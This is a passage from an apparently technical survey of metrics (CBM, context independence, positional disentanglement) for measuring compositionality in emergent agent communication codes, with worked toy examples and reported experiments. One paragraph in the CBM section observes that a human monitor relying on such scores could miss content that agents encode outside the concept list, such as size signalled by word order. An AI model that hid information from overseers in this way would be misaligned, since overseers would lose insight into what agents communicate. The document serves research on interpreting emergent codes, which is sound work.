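The error rates distinguish such codes. An ambiguity is the use of a word for an input that its dictionary entry doesn't fit, such as "ba" for a green object when the dictionary pairs "ba" with red. A paraphrase is the use of a word that has no entry. If messages and phrases have the same length, every word use is a match, an ambiguity or a paraphrase, so CBM, the ambiguity rate and the paraphrase rate add up to 1. The rate of unmatched concepts is the share of concept occurrences for which the dictionary has no word.

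With these rates, the merged-words code shows ambiguity and unmatched concepts, which is typical of a code with too few words. The synonyms code shows only paraphrase, and the sender that is wrong half the time shows only ambiguity.

The ambiguity and paraphrase rates are less reliable when a code has both faults. Suppose a sender describes 10 red, 10 green and 20 blue objects. It uses "ba" for red and green, and splits the blue objects evenly between "be" and "bi". The best dictionary pairs "ba" with red and "be" with blue, and leaves "bi" without a partner. That makes 20 matches, 10 ambiguities and 10 paraphrases. If the sender then uses "bi" for a green object just once, the best dictionary pairs "bi" with green, because this adds one match. The ten uses of "bi" for blue become ambiguities, and the paraphrase rate falls from 25% to 0. The CBM score rises only from 0.50 to 0.53, but the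 diagnosis is now wrong, because "bi" is still almost always a synonym for "be".

### The 2024 experiments

Carmeli and colleagues tested CBM on SHAPE and THING with the GS and QT channels, using agents that described either single concepts or phrases of four concepts:

| Dataset and channel | Words per message | Distinct words | CBM | Ambiguity | Paraphrase | Unmatched concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
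| SHAPE, GS | 1 | 11 | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| SHAPE, QT | 1 | 26 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0 |
| THING, GS | 1 | 18 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0 | 0.55 |
| THING, QT | 1 | 50 | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0 |
| SHAPE, GS | 4 | 16 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0 | 0.01 |
| SHAPE, QT | 4 | 26 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0 |
| THING, GS | 4 | 36 | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0 | 0.28 |
| THING, QT | 4 | 64 | 0.23 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0 |

CBM distinguishes the one-word THING codes, which have nearly equal AMI scores, with 0.38 for GS and 0.73 for QT. The GS sender has only 18 words, so it could match at most 36% of the 50 concepts if all were equally frequent. Its CBM score is therefore about as high as its vocabulary allows.

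On SHAPE, the one-word QT code has a higher AMI but a lower CBM than the GS code. Carmeli and colleagues attribute paraphrases to the QT channel's spare words, but the paraphrase rate is only 0.08, while ambiguity is 0.41. Some of this ambiguity may actually be synonymy, if stray uses caused spare words to be paired with concepts, as in the example above.

The four-word THING codes score 0.24 and 0.23, probably not far above the floor, since codebook agents scored 0.17 on QRC in codes with no visible structure. After two-stage training, the researchers' codebook agents have since reached 1.00 on both THING and SHAPE, so their 2024 conclusion that no code they had tested was anywhere near as compositional as natural language no longer holds for the best codes.

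CBM produces a dictionary as well as a score. For the one-word GS code on SHAPE, the researchers published this dictionary as a graph, which connects 10 of the 17 concepts to a word and leaves one of the sender's 11 words unmatched. Each pair is weighted by its number of uses. The strongest has 98 and the weakest only 4, so the weakest is closer to a pairing of leftovers than to a translation. These weights are therefore important when using such a dictionary to read messages.

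The researchers also report that CBM and AMI correlate well, at 0.70 on SHAPE and 0.79 on THING. But the SHAPE correlation is only about 0.3 among the four codes in the table, and reaches 0.7 if one adds eight further runs in which the researchers deliberately gave the agents unsuitable channels. The two measures therefore agree more on which codes clearly fail than on how the better codes rank.

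### Unsuitable channels and small test sets

The runs with unsuitable channels also test the error rates well. The SHAPE sender whose 1,000 different messages got an AMI of 0 used 3,899 different words in 4,000 positions. Only 46 word uses fitted the best dictionary, and the paraphrase rate was 99%. A THING sender had 8 words and sent one per message to describe phrases of four concepts. Of the 4,000 concept occurrences in the test, 3,332 were of concepts that had no word.

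When messages and phrases differ in length, Carmeli and colleagues recommend also looking at precision and recall. Precision is the number of matches in a message divided by its number of words, and recall is the number of matches divided by the number of concepts in the phrase. A SHAPE sender that used one word for four concepts had a precision of 0.61, while its recall and CBM were both 0.15. Most of its words matched a concept, but its recall and CBM could not exceed 0.25 because one word can match at most one of four concepts.

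CBM counts a repeated word every time it matches. Another SHAPE sender wrote four words for each single concept and had a CBM of 0.41 but a precision of only 0.14. Its CBM score is based on 1,621 matches in 1,000 samples, which is possible only if repetitions count. The right word appeared in 55% of messages, so it must have occurred about three times on average in those messages. CBM would therefore not penalize a sender for writing "ba ba ba ba" for every red object.

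Small test sets inflate the score because the pairing is chosen to fit the same data it is scored on. With a single sample, for example, a message of two different words always fits a phrase of two concepts perfectly. When the researchers varied the amount of data for two of their codes, the scores stabilized above 500 samples. Scores from batches of 100 samples were higher and varied more, with standard deviations of about 0.04.

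### What a high score covers

CBM tests only some of the four conditions that Carmeli and colleagues set for a compositional code. It directly tests whether words map to concepts, but it does not test whether complex messages consist of simple words, which the design of the channel ensures. A code of one-word messages can also score 1.

The agents must also communicate successfully with their complex messages, which CBM can't measure because it doesn't involve the receiver. In the zero-shot regime of *CtD*, for example, Carmeli and colleagues' codebook agents had a CBM of 1.00 on SHAPE but an accuracy of 0.81.

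The last condition is that a message must mean the same as the phrase made up of the matching concepts. If phrases list properties and no message repeats a word, a perfect CBM implies this, because the dictionary then turns every message into its phrase. Lower scores are harder to interpret. In a code with four-word messages and a CBM of 0.7, 24% of messages translate without a mistake if the errors are independent, but 70% do if the errors all occur in the same messages.

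CBM also requires correct labels for every test input, drawn from a finite list of concepts that preferably fall into categories such as colour and shape. Such labels are easy to produce for synthetic objects and much harder for photographs. Training doesn't need the labels, although someone still has to sort the objects into targets and distractors.

CBM is also restrictive because it pairs words and concepts one to one. Context independence (CI), the closest alternative, has the same ideal but is more lenient about spare words. *Emergence of Communication in an Interactive World with Consistent Speakers* (2018) calls CI "one-sided" because it requires a word for every concept but not a concept for every word. CBM also underrates codes that use several symbols together to express a concept. *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language* (2025) takes a less restrictive approach, extracting form-meaning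 pairs from a code and allowing several forms for one meaning. The forms it finds tend to express a single concept, so CBM's assumption of one concept per word looks reasonable.

### Visual content outside the concept list

Omoto and Taniguchi criticised CBM in *EmCom-Diffusion* (July 2026) for depending on a list of concepts. If a word consistently tracks something visible that isn't on the list, CBM gives no credit for it, and the word can even lower the score. Suppose the fixed-order sender adds a third word to each message for the object's size, while the labels mention only colour and shape. The messages now convey more, but the eight concepts are already matched to other words, so the size words count as paraphrases and the score falls from 32/32 to 32/48, or 0.67.

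Omoto and Taniguchi's alternative is to reconstruct the picture from the message. They trained a sender and a receiver on COCO photographs, with messages of eight words from a vocabulary of 256. They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text, to generate each photograph from its message. An image-recognition model measured how similar the generated images were to the originals, and the score is the average over 5,000 photographs not used in training. With DINOv2 as the image-recognition model, emergent messages scored 0.247, compared with 0.022 for random words and 0.438 for human captions. The messages therefore carry visual information, though much less of it appears in the generated images than with human captions.

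To compare the reconstruction method with CBM, Omoto and Taniguchi assembled sets of three photographs. Photograph B looked similar to photograph A and photograph C did not, but the messages for B and C were the same edit distance from A's message. Each method was used to pick out B, and guessing would be right 50% of the time. The reconstruction method generated an image from A's message and chose whichever of B and C looked more like it. For CBM, the researchers translated the three messages into COCO categories with the best-match dictionary and chose the candidate whose categories were more similar to A's.

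| Edit distance from A's message | Reconstruction | CBM |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.7% | 68.8% |
| 3 | 79.5% | 55.3% |

The criticism is correct in principle, but this test is weak evidence for it. The reconstruction method could use the candidate photographs, whereas CBM had only their messages, and the equal edit distances remove much of the information in those messages. Topographic similarity also relies on messages, and the test's design forces it to score exactly 50%.

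The concept list was also more limited than it had to be. Each photograph counted as an example of only one category, the one with the most instances in the picture, although the sender had eight words to describe it. If a photograph showed a banana next to two cats, a word for the banana would get no credit, even though "banana" is on the COCO list. With 80 categories, at most 80 of the 256 words could have a translation. A fairer test would give CBM all the categories in each photograph before attributing CBM's errors to the concept list.

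CBM's defenders can also reply that it measures alignment with human concepts by design. In *CtD*, Carmeli and colleagues call it the most interpretable of the five scores and recommend it for images that have compositional captions. A word for a visual pattern that people have no name for may be informative, but it doesn't make the code easier to read. The reconstruction score doesn't measure compositionality, because with enough examples an image generator could learn each message of a holistic code as a whole and produce equally good pictures. Omoto and Taniguchi also acknowledge that their score doesn't yet show which kinds of visual content the words preserve, such as the identity of objects or their layout.

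This reply is good enough for deciding whether a code is compositional, but it is less convincing if a human monitor wants to know everything the agents tell each other, because then the content outside the list may matter most. Even a CBM score of 1 can't rule out such content. A sender with the eight words of the varying-order code could signal size through word order, putting the colour first for large objects and the shape first for small ones, and the dictionary would still fit every message perfectly.

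## Scoring how well words and concepts predict each other (CI)

Context independence (CI) measures whether a word keeps its meaning regardless of the rest of the message. For example, "ba" is context-independent if it means red in both "ba ki" and "ba ko", but not if it means red only next to "ki". Ben Bogin, Mor Geva and Jonathan Berant introduced the score in 2018, in *Emergence of Communication in an Interactive World with Consistent Speakers*, because the field had no standard measure of compositionality.

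Bogin and colleagues argue that perfect context independence implies compositionality under the "mild assumption" that the code has several words for several properties and the sender can combine them in one message. The assumption excludes codes of one-word messages, which can be context-independent without being compositional. The argument seems right for a perfect score, but it doesn't establish what a score of 0.4 means. A language can also be compositional without a perfect score, since natural language, as they acknowledge, is not fully context-independent.

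The score combines two probabilities. $P(w \mid c)$ is the probability that the sender uses word $w$ for concept $c$, and $P(c \mid w)$ is the probability that word $w$ indicates concept $c$. For each concept, one selects the word that indicates it most reliably, multiplies that word's two probabilities, and averages the products over all concepts:

$$w_c = \arg\max_w P(c \mid w), \qquad \mathrm{CI} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c} P(w_c \mid c)\,P(c \mid w_c)$$

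If the sender uses "ba" for 80% of red objects, and 90% of its uses of "ba" are for red objects, then red contributes $0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$. A score of 1 requires every concept to have a word that the sender always uses for it and never for anything else.

The score averages over concepts, not words, so it is one-sided. A word not selected for any concept has no term in the average and can lower the score only by taking uses away from the selected words.

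### Estimating the probabilities with IBM Model 1

As with CBM, the data don't show which word stands for which concept. The same problem arises in building a bilingual dictionary from translated sentences, where each French sentence is paired with an English one but their individual words aren't matched. *The Mathematics of Statistical Machine Translation* (Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues, 1993) presents a series of models to solve this problem, and Bogin and colleagues use the simplest, IBM Model 1.

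Applied to an emergent code, Model 1 assumes that each word in a message comes from one of the concepts in the phrase, and that before one looks at the word, every concept is equally likely to be its source. Word order therefore has no effect. The model estimates $P(w \mid c)$ with an expectation-maximization algorithm, which repeats two steps:

- Expectation: divide each word's credit among the concepts in its phrase, in proportion to the current estimates of $P(w \mid c)$.
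- Maximization: add up the credit that each concept has received for each word, and divide by the concept's total to get new estimates.

Suppose the data consist of "ba ka" for a red circle and "ba ke" for a red square. At the start, all three words are equally probable for every concept, so each word's credit is split evenly between the two concepts in its message. Red gets half a point for "ba" from each message, half a point for "ka" and half a point for "ke". Since "ba" accounts for 1 of red's 2 points, $P(\text{ba} \mid \text{red})$ rises from 1/3 to 1/2, while the probabilities of "ka" and "ke" given red fall to 1/4 each. Circle gets half a point for "ba" and half a point for "ka", so each has a probability of 1/2 given circle.

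In the second round, "ka" is twice as probable for circle (1/2) as for red (1/4), so circle gets two thirds of the credit for it. Red now has less credit for "ka" and "ke", which raises the share of "ba", and the estimates continue to sharpen:

| Round | Credit for "ka" that goes to circle | $P(\text{ba} \mid \text{red})$ | $P(\text{ka} \mid \text{circle})$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
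| 2 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.90 |

All these numbers approach 1. The example leaves out the empty word, which the full model includes for words that have no counterpart. The first round only counts which items occur together, as the teaching note *Model 1 EM example* shows with German and English sentences. Later rounds improve on this because a word that one concept explains well no longer counts as evidence for another.

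Running the algorithm again with words and concepts swapped gives $P(c \mid w)$. Bogin and colleagues ran it in both directions on 1,000 episodes for each trained model.

*Why Initialization Matters for IBM Model 1* (Toutanova and Galley, 2011) proved that Model 1 can have more than one best solution, so the starting values can affect the result. Brown and colleagues had believed there was always only one. If the only data were "ba ka" for a red circle, the model could pair "ba" with red and "ka" with circle or the other way round, and both solutions would fit equally well. With 10,000 Bulgarian–English sentence pairs, 100 runs from random starting values gave clearly different translation probabilities for about 47% of the words. An emergent code has far fewer words that each occur more often, so the problem should usually be smaller, though it can be severe in codes without structure.

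### The five toy codes

The table gives the two probabilities that Model 1 produces when all starting values are equal. The last column uses a simpler estimate, in which $P(w \mid c)$ is the share of messages about $c$ that contain $w$, and $P(c \mid w)$ is the share of messages containing $w$ that are about $c$.

| Code | $P(w_c \mid c)$ | $P(c \mid w_c)$ | CI, Model 1 | CI, plain frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
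| Fixed order | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Varying order | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Holistic | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/64 (0.016) | 1/16 (0.063) |
| Merged words | 1 | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Synonyms | 1/2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the holistic code, each word occurs equally often with every concept. Model 1's probabilities for the eight words must sum to 1, so each word gets 1/8 given any concept, and each concept likewise gets 1/8 given any word. With plain frequencies, a quarter of the messages about red contain "ba" and a quarter of the messages with "ba" are about red, which gives $1/4 \times 1/4$.

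Model 1 has many equally good solutions for the holistic code. One of them attributes all first words to colours and all second words to shapes, which gives a CI of 1/16. CI can be anywhere between 0 and 1/16, depending on the starting values. The other four codes each have a unique best solution.

The merged-words and synonyms codes both get 0.5, but for opposite reasons, as their two probabilities show. The survey *Emergent Language* (2024) mentions synonyms as a reason to consider CI too restrictive.

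Unlike CBM, CI distinguishes these two codes from the unreliable sender that picks a wrong word half the time. Both probabilities are low for this sender. Its CI is 0.25 with plain frequencies and about 0.15 with Model 1.

The choice of estimate can change the score even for orderly codes. The fixed-order sender that adds a third word for size, which the labels don't mention, still scores 1 with plain frequencies because every red object gets "ba". Under Model 1, the size words take up a third of each concept's probability, and the score falls to 0.67. A CI score is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper reports how the probabilities were estimated.

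### The 2018 experiments

Bogin and colleagues trained agents in a 5 × 5 grid world with coloured blocks. The sender sees the grid and a goal, such as "bring two yellow blocks to the drop-zone", and writes a message of up to 20 words. The receiver sees the grid but not the goal, and has to carry it out in a series of moves. Each goal consists of a mission (collect, paint or bring), a number and a colour. They also ran a simpler referential game with objects in eight colours and five shapes, where the receiver sees a different picture and judges whether its object has the same colour and shape as the sender's.

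The researchers compared several ways to train the sender. Policy gradient, a standard reinforcement learning method, makes choices more probable if they led to a reward. An obverter instead picks the message that it would be most likely to decode correctly itself. The researchers' own method, the context-consistent obverter (CCO), picks the message whose internal representation is closest to that of the goal, so that similar goals get similar messages from the start of training. The order-free variants average a message's words, so word order has no effect.

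| Method | Referential game | Collecting, 3 colours | Collecting, 8 colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Obverter | 0.11 | – | – |
| Obverter, order-free | 0.19 | – | – |
| CCO | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| CCO, order-free | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.44 |

CCO had the highest score in each column. Scores aren't comparable across columns because CI depends on the number of words and concepts, and the agents had 15, 5 and 10 words in the three settings. Policy-gradient agents succeeded in 91% of referential games despite a CI of 0.03, so context independence was not necessary for success in those games.

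Two artificial senders serve as baselines in collecting tasks that also involved numbers. One sent random messages and scored between 0.01 and 0.03. The other used a holistic code, with a fixed random sequence of words for each task, and scored between 0.09 and 0.17. CCO scored between 0.29 and 0.62 in the same settings, so its codes had more structure than consistency alone would produce, although most were far from perfect.

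As the number of missions rose from one to three, CI fell from 0.42 to 0.20 for CCO and from 0.29 to 0.25 for the order-free variant. These scores don't support the researchers' expectation that agents would use words more consistently if they had to handle several missions.

### Other versions of the score

In *Developmentally motivated emergence of compositional communication via template transfer*, Korbak, Kuciński and colleagues (2019) define CI with plain frequencies. They first trained a receiver with two specialised senders, one for colour and one for shape, and then gave it a new sender that had to describe both. The resulting codes had a topographic similarity of 0.85 but a CI of only 0.18.

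Part of the gap comes from words with two meanings. In an example code from Korbak and colleagues, the word "8" means magenta in first position and box in second, and CI ignores positions. But this can't explain the whole gap, because applying their definition by hand gives the example a score of about 0.62. Perhaps their program divided each word's count by the total number of word–concept pairs, as in the first round of Model 1. A perfect two-word code would then score only 0.25, and the example about 0.15.

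*Catalytic Role Of Noise And Necessity Of Inductive Biases* (Kuciński, Kołodziej and colleagues, 2021) also bases CI on whether a message contains a word. Its main experiment had five words for four colours and four shapes, so some words needed two meanings. Even a perfectly regular code that reuses three words across the two positions would score only about 0.68.

*gComm* (2021) presents an environment for training agents. It keeps the translation model but uses CI to support the weaker claim that the sender's messages are related to what the sender sees. The paper measures compositionality separately, with topographic similarity.

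*Cognitively-Inspired Emergent Communication via Knowledge Graphs for Assisting the Visually Impaired* (2025) uses whole messages instead of words in the formula, so the score can't distinguish the fixed-order code from the holistic one. In both codes, each message identifies one object and each concept is spread over four messages, so both would score $1 \times 1/4 = 0.25$.

### Why CI and CBM differ

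CI and CBM start from the same data, but CBM builds one dictionary for the whole code. CI picks a word for each concept separately, so red and green can both be matched with "ba". CI also gives every concept equal weight, whereas CBM counts word uses. If a sender uses "ba" for 90 red and 10 green objects, CBM pairs "ba" with red and scores 0.9. CI scores red 0.9 and green 0.1, for an average of 0.5.

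The most consequential difference is that CI chooses the most exclusive word, even if the sender hardly ever uses it. Suppose a sender describes red objects with "ba" 95% of the time, and 95% of the uses of "ba" are for red. The other 5% of the time it writes "xu", which it never uses for anything else. "Xu" indicates red with certainty, so CI selects it:

| Word | $P(w \mid \text{red})$ | $P(\text{red} \mid w)$ | Product |
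|---|---|---|---|
| ba | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| xu | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

Red contributes 0.05 instead of 0.90, although a listener who knew only "ba" would rarely misunderstand this sender. CBM would pair red with "ba" and count 95% of its uses for red objects as matches. CI would avoid this flaw if it chose the word with the largest product.

Something similar could happen in a code that Bogin and colleagues give as an example of fairly high context independence (CI 0.74). The sender describes five colours and three numbers. It usually writes "5 6" for one grey block, "5 0" for two and "1" for three. Both "5" and "1" occur only with grey, so they tie on plain frequencies, although "5" covers twice as many cases. Blue and the number three have similar ties. Treating the 15 printed messages as the whole code gives a CI of 0.84 if each tie goes to the more common word and 0.71 if it goes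 to the rarer one.

Model 1 resolves these ties because it splits the probability for "1" between "grey" and "three", giving each only about 0.5. It doesn't solve the problem in general, and its estimates for rare words are a known weakness. Moore (2004), in *Improving IBM Word-Alignment Model 1*, reduced alignment errors by about 30% with three changes, one of which was smoothing these estimates. The same smoothing might make CI less sensitive to stray words.

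### Partial alignment and low scores

Multiplying two probabilities also makes CI fall faster than CBM when a code is only partly orderly. If the proper word has a probability of 0.8 in both directions, CBM is about 0.8 and CI about $0.8^2 = 0.64$. The codebook agents that Carmeli and colleagues trained in two stages roughly follow this pattern. On COCO photographs they had a CBM of 0.638 and a CI of 0.342. The researchers also repeated the second stage with a single target instead of 20, which made the codes less orderly:

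| Dataset | Targets | CBM | CBM squared | CI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPE | 20 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 0.999 |
| SHAPE | 1 | 0.883 | 0.78 | 0.709 |
| COCO | 20 | 0.638 | 0.41 | 0.342 |
| COCO | 1 | 0.357 | 0.13 | 0.117 |

CI is always close to the square of CBM or a little below it, so a COCO score of 0.342 doesn't mean that only a third of the words correspond to concepts. It is also unclear which concepts the CI average includes. If the COCO concepts that never occur in the test phrases counted as zeros, CI couldn't exceed 52/80, or 0.65, and the average for the concepts that do occur would be at least 0.53.

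Carmeli and colleagues consider CI less interpretable than CBM, particularly when compositionality is low, because it requires training a statistical model. The training is a minor drawback, since it involves only two small tables of probabilities. The more serious problem is that very different codes can produce the same low score. A product of 0.25 can mean that both probabilities are 0.5, or that a perfectly clear word appears only a quarter of the time. In codes with little structure, the selected words may also depend on the starting values.

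CBM has a similar problem, because its dictionary for the holistic code is just as arbitrary. CI has the advantage of scoring this code close to 0, while CBM gives it 0.25. A low CI is therefore good evidence that a code lacks a one-to-one vocabulary, but it doesn't show what is wrong. Researchers could make the score much more informative by also reporting the selected word and both probabilities for each concept.

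## Scoring what each position carries (POS)

A code scores high on positional disentanglement (POS) if each position in a message carries information about only one attribute, as in the fixed-order code. POS needs no dictionary because it scores positions rather than individual words.

Chaabouni and colleagues introduced POS in 2020 to complement topographic similarity, which doesn't show how a code combines its words. Two of their three miniature languages have the same topographic similarity, 0.75, but the one that mostly keeps a fixed word order scores 0.79 on POS, while the other, which doesn't, scores 0.43.

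The idea comes from representation learning, the study of how neural networks encode data internally. Researchers call a representation disentangled if each part captures one independent property of the data, for example one number for an object's colour and another for its size. Chen and colleagues proposed a measure of this, the mutual information gap, in 2018, and Chaabouni and colleagues later adapted it to messages.

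For each position $j$, one calculates the mutual information between the word in that position, $s_j$, and every attribute. The attribute with the highest value is $a_1^j$ and the runner-up is $a_2^j$. POS is the gap between the two, divided by the entropy of the position and averaged over all $n$ positions:

$$\mathrm{POS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{I(s_j;a_1^j)-I(s_j;a_2^j)}{H(s_j)}$$

The subtraction lowers the score of a position that mixes attributes. The division keeps the result between 0 and 1, since a position can't carry more information than its entropy. A position that always holds the same word has an entropy of 0, so it is left out. The calculation finds the best attribute for each position separately, so there is no need to know in advance which position belongs to which attribute.

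### The five toy codes

In all five toy codes the two positions have the same values, so one row per code is enough:

| Code | Entropy of a position (bits) | Best attribute (bits) | Second-best attribute (bits) | POS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Varying order | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Holistic | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Merged words | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Synonyms | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.67 |

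The varying-order code scores 0 although each of its words is unambiguous. In half of the messages, the first position holds a colour word, which gives the full 2 bits about colour. In the other half, it holds a shape word, which still gives 1 bit about colour because of the parity rule. For example, if the first word is "ke", the object is a square (number 2) and the sum of the two numbers must be odd, so the colour is red or blue. The average is $(2 + 1)/2 = 1.5$ bits. By the same reasoning, the first position gives 1.5 bits about shape, so the gap is zero. If the sender chose the order by coin toss instead, a shape word would give no information about colour, and vice versa, so both values would be 1 bit and the gap would still be zero.

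POS therefore gives the same score to a code with free word order and a code whose words mean nothing. Even slight irregularity in word order also lowers the score sharply. POS would be 0.65 if the fixed-order sender swapped its two words in a random 10% of messages, and 0.36 if it swapped them in 25%.

The miniature language with a POS of 0.43 has a partly free word order. Each message contains two copies of a word for the first attribute and one word for the second attribute, placed second or third. The first position always encodes the first attribute, which contributes 0.33 of the 0.43. The same language scores 1 on bag-of-symbols disentanglement (BOS), the version of the score that ignores order.

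POS gives the merged-words code a score of 1 because it doesn't measure how much of the object a message describes. A sender that wrote the colour word twice and never mentioned the shape would also score 1, since both positions would carry information only about colour. For the same reason, an attribute may take up several positions without lowering the score. In another of the miniature languages, the first two positions jointly encode one attribute and the third encodes the other, and POS is 1.

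Synonyms lower the score because they raise a position's entropy without adding information. The score is 2/3 with two words per concept and would be 2/4 with four.

Trained agents show both effects. In *CtD*, Carmeli and colleagues had agents describe ten handwritten digits in one-word messages, using codebooks with more words than necessary. One pair of agents ended up with four words for the ten digits and had a POS of 0.987, though its game accuracy was 34% and its CBM was 0.399. Another pair, which had two words for most digits, played almost perfectly but had a POS of 0.801.

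### Codes without a meaningful order

POS is relevant only if the agents can use word order. The codebook sender in *CtD* picks words only by their similarity to its internal vector, so nothing ties an attribute to a position. Carmeli and colleagues call the result a "bag-of-words message". On THING, the codebook agents that went through both training stages scored 1.00 on both CBM and CI, but 0.03 on POS.

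The agents that skipped the first stage also had a POS of 0.03, although their CBM was only 0.26. On SHAPE, the two regimes had POS scores of 0.045 and 0.041 but CBM scores of 1.00 and 0.47. POS does not distinguish codes with a perfect dictionary from muddled ones. Even the small positive scores mean little, because the best attribute always has at least as much information as the second best, so any chance difference between attributes pushes the score above 0.

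Carmeli and colleagues conclude that POS is "less relevant" to their experiments, since they don't assume that positions have meaning. This is a good reason to disregard it for the codebook channel, but a weaker one for GS and QT, whose recurrent networks could easily develop a fixed order. Those agents also scored low when describing phrases, mostly below 0.1 on THING and SHAPE. The highest POS for multi-word messages in the study's main table is 0.310, for QT agents on COCO. (The accompanying text gives 0.342, which is the table's CI score for codebook agents on COCO.) POS alone doesn't show whether the low scores reflect free word order or a lack of structure.

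Kuciński and colleagues faced the opposite situation. The design of their agents made word order matter, so they reported POS and left out BOS.

### Codes that need positions

Some channels have too few words to give each attribute value its own, so agents have to use position. In *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties*, Kaszyński (2026) trained agents to communicate about properties that no single picture shows. The sender watches a simulated video of a ball that slides down a ramp and bounces. Friction affects how fast the ball slides and elasticity affects how high it bounces, and each has five possible values. The receiver gets messages about two balls and has to judge which is more elastic and which has more friction.

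A message has two positions, each filled by one of the same five words. The two properties have ten values in total, so to convey both precisely, a sender has to use the same word for an elasticity value in one position and a friction value in the other. Separate parts of the sender's network produce the two words, and the receiver's input keeps the positions separate.

Even under these conditions, training did not reliably produce a positional code. Over 80 runs with different random starting values, the average POS was 0.444, and 43 runs scored above 0.4. Those 43 runs had an accuracy of 79.3% on new combinations of friction and elasticity, compared with 75.9% for the others. In the lower-scoring runs, both positions carried information about both properties.

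The result was much more reliable with four senders that wrote two words each. Kaszyński took eight evenly spaced frames from each 24-frame video and showed each sender only two of them. POS then averaged 0.999, and all 80 runs scored above 0.4. A single sender with four positions averaged only 0.345, so message length doesn't explain the high score. POS was still 0.998 when the frames were distributed at random, so the score doesn't depend on each sender seeing a particular phase of the movement. Kaszyński suggests that the receiver can combine independent partial messages more easily if each word has a clear meaning.

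The second example comes from *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (Anand, Chandrasekaran and Chaitanya, 2026), in which one large language model, GLM-5, sends messages to another, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The models' weights stay fixed ("frozen"), and an optimiser rewrites each model's prompt after reading a sample of its past rounds. The only feedback is whether the receiver picked the right object.

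The objects are strings of four letters from an alphabet of eight, and each message has 12 binary symbols. Specifying one of eight letters takes 3 bits, so a code can give each letter its own block of three positions and use all 12. In such a code, a symbol such as "g" means something different in every position, and two words would have to cover 32 concepts (eight letters in each of four places). CBM and CI are therefore of little use here, but POS suits this code. Each position carries 1 bit about one letter and nothing about the others, so a perfect code scores 1.

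The models' code scored 0.853. With the optimised prompts and no memory of earlier rounds, the receiver identified new objects among eight candidates 90.6% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. A receiver without a codebook could reach 58.9% by exploiting repeated letters, since a repeated letter produces a repeated block. The optimisers had also written the same block code into both prompts, so people could read it there instead of inferring it from the score.

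The code was more regular than a POS of 0.853 may suggest. Anand and colleagues also found that a letter got its usual block 95% of the time. If about half of the symbols in the remaining blocks are wrong, each position has an error rate of 2.5% and carries only 0.83 bits about its letter instead of 1, which is enough to explain most of the shortfall from a perfect code's score. The perfect score is also a slightly too strict standard, because it assumes all 4,096 possible objects, and the models had played with only 462. In a sample of that size, letters in different places are slightly correlated by chance.

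POS suits this code because each letter has its own block. Regularity alone isn't enough for a high score. In the same study, a perfect place-value code, which encodes the whole object as one number, scores only 0.329.

### Shuffling the words

Before calculating POS, it therefore helps to test whether the receiver relies on word order, by shuffling the words within messages it understands and measuring its accuracy again. If accuracy stays the same, the receiver doesn't rely on order, and a low POS isn't evidence against the code being compositional. If accuracy drops sharply, the receiver does use order, and a low POS is evidence that the positions mix several attributes.

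Chaabouni and colleagues tested two trained codes for objects with two attributes of 100 values each. Messages had three words from a vocabulary of 100. Both pairs of agents described new combinations with more than 99% accuracy, but one code had a POS of 0.70 and the other had a POS of 0.05. The researchers kept only the messages that the receiver had decoded correctly, then moved every word to a different position. With both codes, the receiver now got both attributes right for 0% of objects. So the low-scoring code depended on word order as much as the other. Its score was low because each position carried information about both attributes.

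They also tested the positions one at a time, keeping one word in place and replacing the others with words from other messages. The table gives information in bits, converted from values that appear to use natural logarithms. Full information about an attribute would be 6.6 bits, and guessing would give an accuracy of 1%.

| Code | Position kept | Information about attribute 1 | Information about attribute 2 | Accuracy on attribute 1 | Accuracy on attribute 2 |
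|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POS 0.70 | first | 1.6 | 2.9 | 1% | 3% |
| POS 0.70 | second | 0.3 | 6.0 | 1% | 68% |
| POS 0.70 | third | 6.4 | 0.2 | 89% | 1% |
| POS 0.05 | first | 2.5 | 2.8 | 4% | 5% |
| POS 0.05 | second | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4% | 4% |
| POS 0.05 | third | 3.1 | 2.6 | 8% | 5% |

The score of 0.70 is the average of two nearly clean positions, at roughly 0.9 or above, and a mixed one, at about 0.2. The receiver needs the mixed first position despite its low score, because the second position uses only 96 different words and the third only 98, too few for 100 values. The first word helps to resolve the remaining ambiguities. When the researchers kept the first and third words and replaced the second, accuracy on attribute 1 was 100% instead of 89%. Reporting each position's score separately would reveal this division of labour.

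Kaszyński used a similar test to check whether a receiver reads individual positions. Kaszyński kept a sender with a POS of 0.753 fixed and trained a receiver to answer a new question, whether ball A is more elastic than ball B is rough. Only one word in each message is relevant. Blanking the elasticity word for ball A lowered accuracy by 14.7 percentage points, and blanking the friction word for ball B lowered it by 15.2. The losses for the two irrelevant words were 0.4 and 2.9 points. This is stronger evidence than POS alone, because mutual information shows only that a word is related to a property, not that the receiver uses the word.

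The shuffling test can also mislead, because a receiver trained only on "ba ka" may fail on "ka ba" even though both words are unambiguous. A drop in accuracy therefore shows only that this receiver depends on word order. The order may still carry no information that the words lack. To check, one can train a new receiver on shuffled messages. If it is as accurate as the original, the words alone are sufficient.

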